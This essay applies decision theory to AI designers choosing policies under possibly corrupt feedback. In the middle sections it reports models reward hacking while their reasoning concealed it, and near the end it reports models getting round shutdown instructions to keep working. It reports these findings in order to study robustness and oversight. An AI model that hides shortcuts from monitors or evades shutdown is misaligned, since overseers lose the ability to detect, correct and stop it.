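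Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate the designer from the agent in their model. The designer has the preferences, produces the agent and decides whether to deploy it. The prior expresses the designer's uncertainty, although many researchers interpret it as the agent's. Part of that uncertainty is about facts, and the rest is what the paper calls specification uncertainty. Designers could in principle write down exactly what they want, but they don't know what that description would be until they have done the work.

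### Judging whole policies

Wald took the designer's view. As Manski explains, Wald judged a whole rule for turning data into actions by its average result over all the data it might receive in a given state of the world. This can make the competing decision rules much more similar.

The agent's feedback gives a perfect score on every task if it is corrupt, and on 5% of tasks if it is intact. The designers could have the agent do something safer after a perfect score and follow its feedback after any lower one. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance of corruption.

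| Policy | Average if intact | Average if corrupt | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Always check | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Always fall back | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Follow, but check after a perfect score | 0.985 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.927 |
| Follow, but fall back after a perfect score | 0.973 | 0.45 | 0.028 | 0.920 |

Always checking and always falling back are now dominated. Minimax regret selects falling back after a perfect score, and so does maximin once the designers discard the dominated options. Bayesian designers prefer checking after a perfect score, but only by about 0.006. The rules nearly agree because the score separates the two states so well. If corrupt feedback could also give ordinary scores, both new policies would sometimes follow it and earn 0, and the rules would diverge again.

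Designers who choose a policy by a worst-case rule can still build a Bayesian agent. An agent falls back after a perfect score if its prior probability of corruption is above 20%, so designers who want that policy could install a prior of 25% even if their own estimate is 10%. By the complete class theorem, a suitable prior exists for every admissible policy in a finite problem.

Dynamic consistency matters more for an agent that makes its own plans than for designers who ship a fixed policy. The designers have already committed to the policy, but the agent will compare its options again after each observation. It needs a rule under which its original plan still ranks best at that point, and Bayesian expected value is the simplest such rule.

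Savage's axioms are of limited help to designers. Manski writes that theorems based on such axioms "seek to interpret choices, not to predict or prescribe them", and designers have no choices to interpret until they have worked out what they want and what might happen.

Designers also have to justify their choice to users and regulators who may not share their prior. Manski observes that conclusions drawn from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong assumptions lead to sharp disputes. Someone who thinks corruption is 40% likely has little reason to accept an average that assumes a 10% probability, but can accept that a policy loses at most 0.05 in either state, provided they agree that the list of states is complete. Designers therefore have good reason to report worst-case figures, even if they choose by expected value.

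### If the designers can measure the error rate

Bayesian expected value works best when the designers know how often feedback is wrong. If they audit 100 tasks by hand and find corrupt feedback on 10, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 6% to 17%. In the original three-option example, following the feedback is the best option whenever the rate is below 43%, so it is best under every prior in that range, and maxmin expected utility and Gamma-minimax regret recommend it too. If a smaller audit found corrupt feedback on 3 tasks out of 10, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%. A Bayesian with an estimate of 30% would still follow the feedback, but a maxmin agent would check.

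A measured rate can go out of date, though, as a recent case at Google shows. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning the model writes before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

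Anyone tracking shortcuts by counting mentions would therefore have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. The signs of hacking per mention rose by a factor of 1.26/0.39, or about 3.2, so a correction calculated at the start would have been badly wrong by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect in open models trained with a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. These models learned to hack while their reasoning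 described an honest attempt at the problem.

Automatic graders also make errors. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes using them to look for several kinds of behaviour in responses to 50,000 random user prompts, and warns that many of the positives are likely false. This is expected when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 response in 1,000, and a grader catches 90% of cases but also flags 1% of responses without it. Out of 50,000 responses, it will flag about 45 real cases and 500 false ones.

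Designers can correct for this only if they know the grader's error rates very accurately. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% and they thought it was 0.9%, they would estimate the behaviour at more than twice its true frequency. If they thought it was 1.1%, their estimate would be below zero. Human raters present the same problem.

Error rates can also fall from one model to the next, so a rate measured on an older model may be too high for its successor. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

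A set of priors is a sensible way to allow for such changes. If designers thought the rate of corruption might roughly triple during training, as the hacking per mention did in Google's run, a measured 10% would become a range of up to about 32%, and following would still be best across that range. A measured 15% would become a range of up to 48%, which passes the 43% threshold, so the choice of rule would matter again.

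### If they can limit its size

Sometimes designers can't say how often feedback is wrong but do know how far wrong it can be. Minimax regret then has the advantage, because it can use such a limit without any probabilities. Manski gives a general formula for dividing tasks between two options, A and B, when each has a known lowest value L and highest value U and either could be better:

share given to B = (U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ]

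Suppose an established method is worth between 0.4 and 0.5, and a new one between 0.2 and 0.9. The largest possible regret is 0.5 from using only the established method and 0.3 from using only the new one. The formula assigns the new method 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the tasks, which reduces the largest regret to about 0.19. A maximin agent would use only the established method, while a Bayesian who expected the middle of each range would use only the new one.

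Several wide ranges can combine into a narrow one. In an example of Manski's, records from three doctors put the survival rate of their patients between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Both ends of that range come from the two widest of the original three. Designers could combine ranges from several groups of raters in the same way, but only if all the groups judge the same behaviour by the same standard. Otherwise, the combined range may be wrong for every group.

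If feedback can be corrupted in any way at all, every possible world has a counterpart with the same feedback but opposite true rewards, so no decision rule can learn from the feedback. Designers in that position would do better to look for feedback they can check against other sources than to debate which rule to use.

### If mistakes are permanent

An agent can act on its best estimate when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, because each one does little harm and the agent learns from it. For example, an agent that followed corrupt feedback on the first of 1,000 tasks, and learned of the error straight away, would lose 0.45 only once. If a mistake is permanent, a wrong prior can do far more damage, as in the trap bandit, so the worst case deserves more weight.

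Designers then have to decide which outcomes are bad enough to guard against. Marklund and colleagues argue that neither of the usual measures, regret and the lowest possible value, is suitable. A policy can have large regret and still do a lot of good. The lowest possible value is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry about AI is that an agent with the wrong goal will cause harm as a side effect. They compare such harm to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a disaster for the animals but not as bad as if the people had set out to torture them.

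They propose two other reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Any result below it is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so they need a measure of degree. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, these events are statistically independent of the true reward and follow the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for an η between 0 and 1, if

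V ≤ V∅ − η · (V∅ − V⊥)

An η of 1 means the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary arrangement of its parts, and an η of 0.5 means it has undone half of that.

In the small example, a person has already moved a marker on a grid towards a good spot and will keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the marker's present position and 3.7 from further improvement. An arbitrary position is worth 0 on average, so a performance of 3.9 (half the baseline) or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

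Marklund and colleagues also use the building game Minecraft to argue that the drop matches what people mean by a catastrophe. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks. A program of 12 symbols can destroy the city by filling the world with random blocks, and an equally simple one can do so by filling it with air. But such a short program is very unlikely to produce the worst city the player can imagine, where every building resembles a giant spider. This argument is informal, and they acknowledge that someone could contrive a programming language in which the best city had the shortest description.

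The measure distinguishes cases that have the same regret. Suppose not deploying the agent and the safe default are both worth 0.45, while following corrupt feedback is worth 0 and has a regret of 0.45. Following the feedback is a complete catastrophe if the orthogonal value is also 0, but only about 4% of the way to one, closer to the broken vase, if the orthogonal value is −10.

The definition has two weaknesses as a safety standard. First, V is an average over the designer's prior, so a good average can hide a small chance of ruin. On the grid, a policy with a 95% chance of yielding 9 and a 5% chance of yielding 0 averages 8.55, which counts as an improvement on the baseline. Designers can address this by applying the threshold in every state of the world instead of on average. Second, the threshold is relative, so a given η permits a larger loss when the possible catastrophe is worse.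 Designers can address this by choosing a smaller η when more is at stake.

### Expected value with a floor

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a rule in 1952 that can use such a threshold. The designers give their best single prior and also a floor, c, and the agent maximises expected value among the options that never fall below the floor:

max over a of Σ p(w) · V(a, w), subject to V(a, w) ≥ c for every w

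The table applies this to the three-option example with a 10% chance of corruption, allowing the agent to divide its tasks.

| Floor | Best choice | Expected value | True reward if corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Follow on half, check on half | 0.785 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | Check | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.42 | Check on 60%, fall back on 40% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | Fall back | 0.45 | 0.45 |

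A floor of 0 gives the Bayesian choice, and a floor of 0.45, the highest any option can guarantee, gives the maximin choice. Up to 0.40, each 0.01 increase in the floor lowers expected value by about 0.006. Beyond that, each increase lowers it by 0.044, more than seven times as much. Designers who want some protection therefore have a good reason to stop at 0.40, even if they haven't decided exactly how far they distrust their prior.

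The floor leads to the same choices as epsilon-contamination, because in both cases the agent trades expected value against the worst case. But the floor is easier to discuss. A designer can ask an engineer or a regulator how bad a result would be acceptable, while few people could say whether ε should be 0.3 or 0.4.

Designers can use the definition of catastrophe to set the floor. If not deploying the agent is worth 0.45, the orthogonal value is −1 and the designers will tolerate an η of 0.1, the floor is 0.45 − 0.1 × 1.45, or about 0.31. The agent could then follow its feedback on about 24% of tasks and check on the rest. If the designers set η to 0, the floor would equal the baseline of 0.45, the agent would always have to fall back, and deploying it would be pointless.

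A floor limits the damage from a wrong prior. In the trap bandit, each pull of the trap arm loses 9.3 on average in a risky world, while each pull of the other arm gains 0.3. A floor of 0 on the average payoff per pull would let the agent choose the trap arm on at most about 3% of pulls, however safe it believed the world to be. But the floor applies only to the average, and a single pull of the trap arm could still lose 1,000. If even one such loss would be unacceptable, the designers have to rule the arm out.

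The floor has the same weakness as other worst-case rules over a list of worlds, because it applies to every listed world regardless of probability. If the designers add the saboteur who makes checking worth −1, checking no longer meets a floor of 0.40, however improbable the saboteur is. They can reduce this problem by applying the floor to the lowest expected value over a set of priors.

Designers should also apply the floor to the whole policy. In the example of the rater with an unknown fault, submitting the work meets a floor of 0.4 before the report arrives but would fail it afterwards. This reversal doesn't occur if the designers set the floor on the policy and the system picks the policy with the highest expected value among those that meet it.

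### If there is someone to ask

A safe default or a human check makes every rule less dangerous. It helps worst-case rules most, because they would otherwise have only bad options. But the check has to be good enough. Suppose the human checker catches a share s of corrupt feedback, and the agent earns 0 when they miss it. Checking is worth 0.4s on average when the feedback is corrupt. If s is below about 61%, checking is never the best option under any prior, because a mixture of following the feedback and falling back on the safe default does better whether or not the feedback is corrupt. An agent that used minimax regret and couldn't mix its options would still ask, even if the checker caught only one case in ten.

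*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) analyses an agent that can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser must never take an action that causes a lasting loss of value, and it must have at least some small probability, ε, of taking a nearly optimal action.

The agent has a list of N hypotheses about the world and begins by treating them as equally likely. In essence, it then does the following:

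1. It picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a while it looks for actions that would be nearly optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before acting, it goes through all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every one of them.
3. If it can't find such an action, it lets the adviser act, and updates its beliefs on what the adviser does.
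4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small limit, δ.

The agent therefore uses Bayesian reasoning to judge what would be useful and something close to worst-case reasoning to judge what is safe. It hands over only when the hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so it learns at least a certain amount from each handover on average. Because the total it can learn about N hypotheses is limited, the expected number of handovers is at most of order ln N / (δε). With ten hypotheses, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.01, Kosoy's bound is about 6,000. A smaller δ means more handovers, while a larger one makes the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis. With these numbers, the chance of dropping it is at most 9%, averaged over the ten hypotheses.

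The agent's total regret over n steps grows at most in proportion to n^(3/4). Ignoring constants, its average regret per step is at most 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million.

The result also covers corrupt states, in which both the reward signal and the adviser become unreliable. The agent must start outside them, the adviser must never lead it into one from outside, and there must be a nearly optimal way to stay out. The house robot would then stay out of the shower because its human adviser never goes in, without having to find out whether the sensor there works. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent with golden handcuffs depends on its mentors in a similar way.

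In a comment on the post, michaelcohen objects that the result seems to apply only where the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof sets aside states that the agent can't reach from the start. But this step doesn't exclude traps, since an agent may reach a state and have no way back. Kosoy's own, more serious reservation is that the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. This is unrealistic for people, and the model therefore doesn't apply when the AI's purpose is to prevent catastrophes that people can't.

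A human check is also useless if the agent evades it. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that they would be shut down if they started the next task. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got round the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

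An agent that maximises expected value will evade shutdown whenever the task is worth more than the penalty. If the penalty is 100 and finishing the task is worth 101, it evades. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction strict priority. The agent first rejects every action that would violate the instruction, then compares the rest by how well they do the task. This resembles a floor, except that no amount of task value can justify an exception. The priority needs careful wording, because an agent that applied it to the probability of a failed shutdown would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce that probability by one in a billion.

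### If every copy makes the same mistake

Developers usually run many copies of an agent, so whether the copies' errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose 10,000 copies each handle one task, and each has a 10% chance of receiving corrupt feedback. If all of them follow their feedback and the errors are independent, the total true reward will almost certainly be between 8,900 and 9,100. The expected value is then a good forecast of the actual total, and the Bayesian rule is hard to fault.

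If all the copies rely on the same faulty reward model, there is a 90% chance of a total of 10,000 and a 10% chance of 0. The expected total is still 9,000, so a Bayesian who cares only about the average is indifferent between the two cases. Rules that hedge have an advantage here, and they no longer need to randomize. If half the copies follow and half check, the total is either 8,500 or 2,000, so the floor of 0.20 per task is guaranteed rather than just expected. A Bayesian might also hedge if losing everything would be more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth.

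A shared error also makes a small trial very informative. Suppose 100 copies check their feedback first while the rest wait, and a check reveals whether the common source is corrupt. The other 9,900 then follow their feedback if the source is intact and fall back if it isn't. The total is 9,970 with intact feedback and 4,495 with corrupt feedback, at most 30 less than if the designers had known the answer from the start. With a 10% chance of corruption, the trial has a higher Bayesian expected value than sending out all the copies at once, and it also has a lower maximum regret. Maximin selects having every copy fall back instead, but only because that guarantees 4,500, which is 5 more than the trial guarantees. If errors were independent, the same trial would show how often feedback is wrong, but not whether any particular waiting copy's feedback is wrong.

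The trial works only if the check is independent of the faulty source. The Google run suggests that checkers who rely on the model's own account of its work could miss more than a third of the shortcuts.

### What developers commit to

Google's stated policy on corrupt feedback is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google gives the accidental run as a reason. In the terms used here, the designers commit before training to give up one use of a signal so that it stays informative. The policy limits what the training process may act on, but it doesn't set a prior, a floor or a limit on regret for the deployed model.

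Google's report also assesses the model against critical capability levels, which are thresholds for dangerous abilities, and sets out the key assumptions it used to assess the risk of losing control. Such a threshold is more like a floor than an average, but it applies to what the model can do and doesn't specify how the model should choose when its feedback may be wrong.
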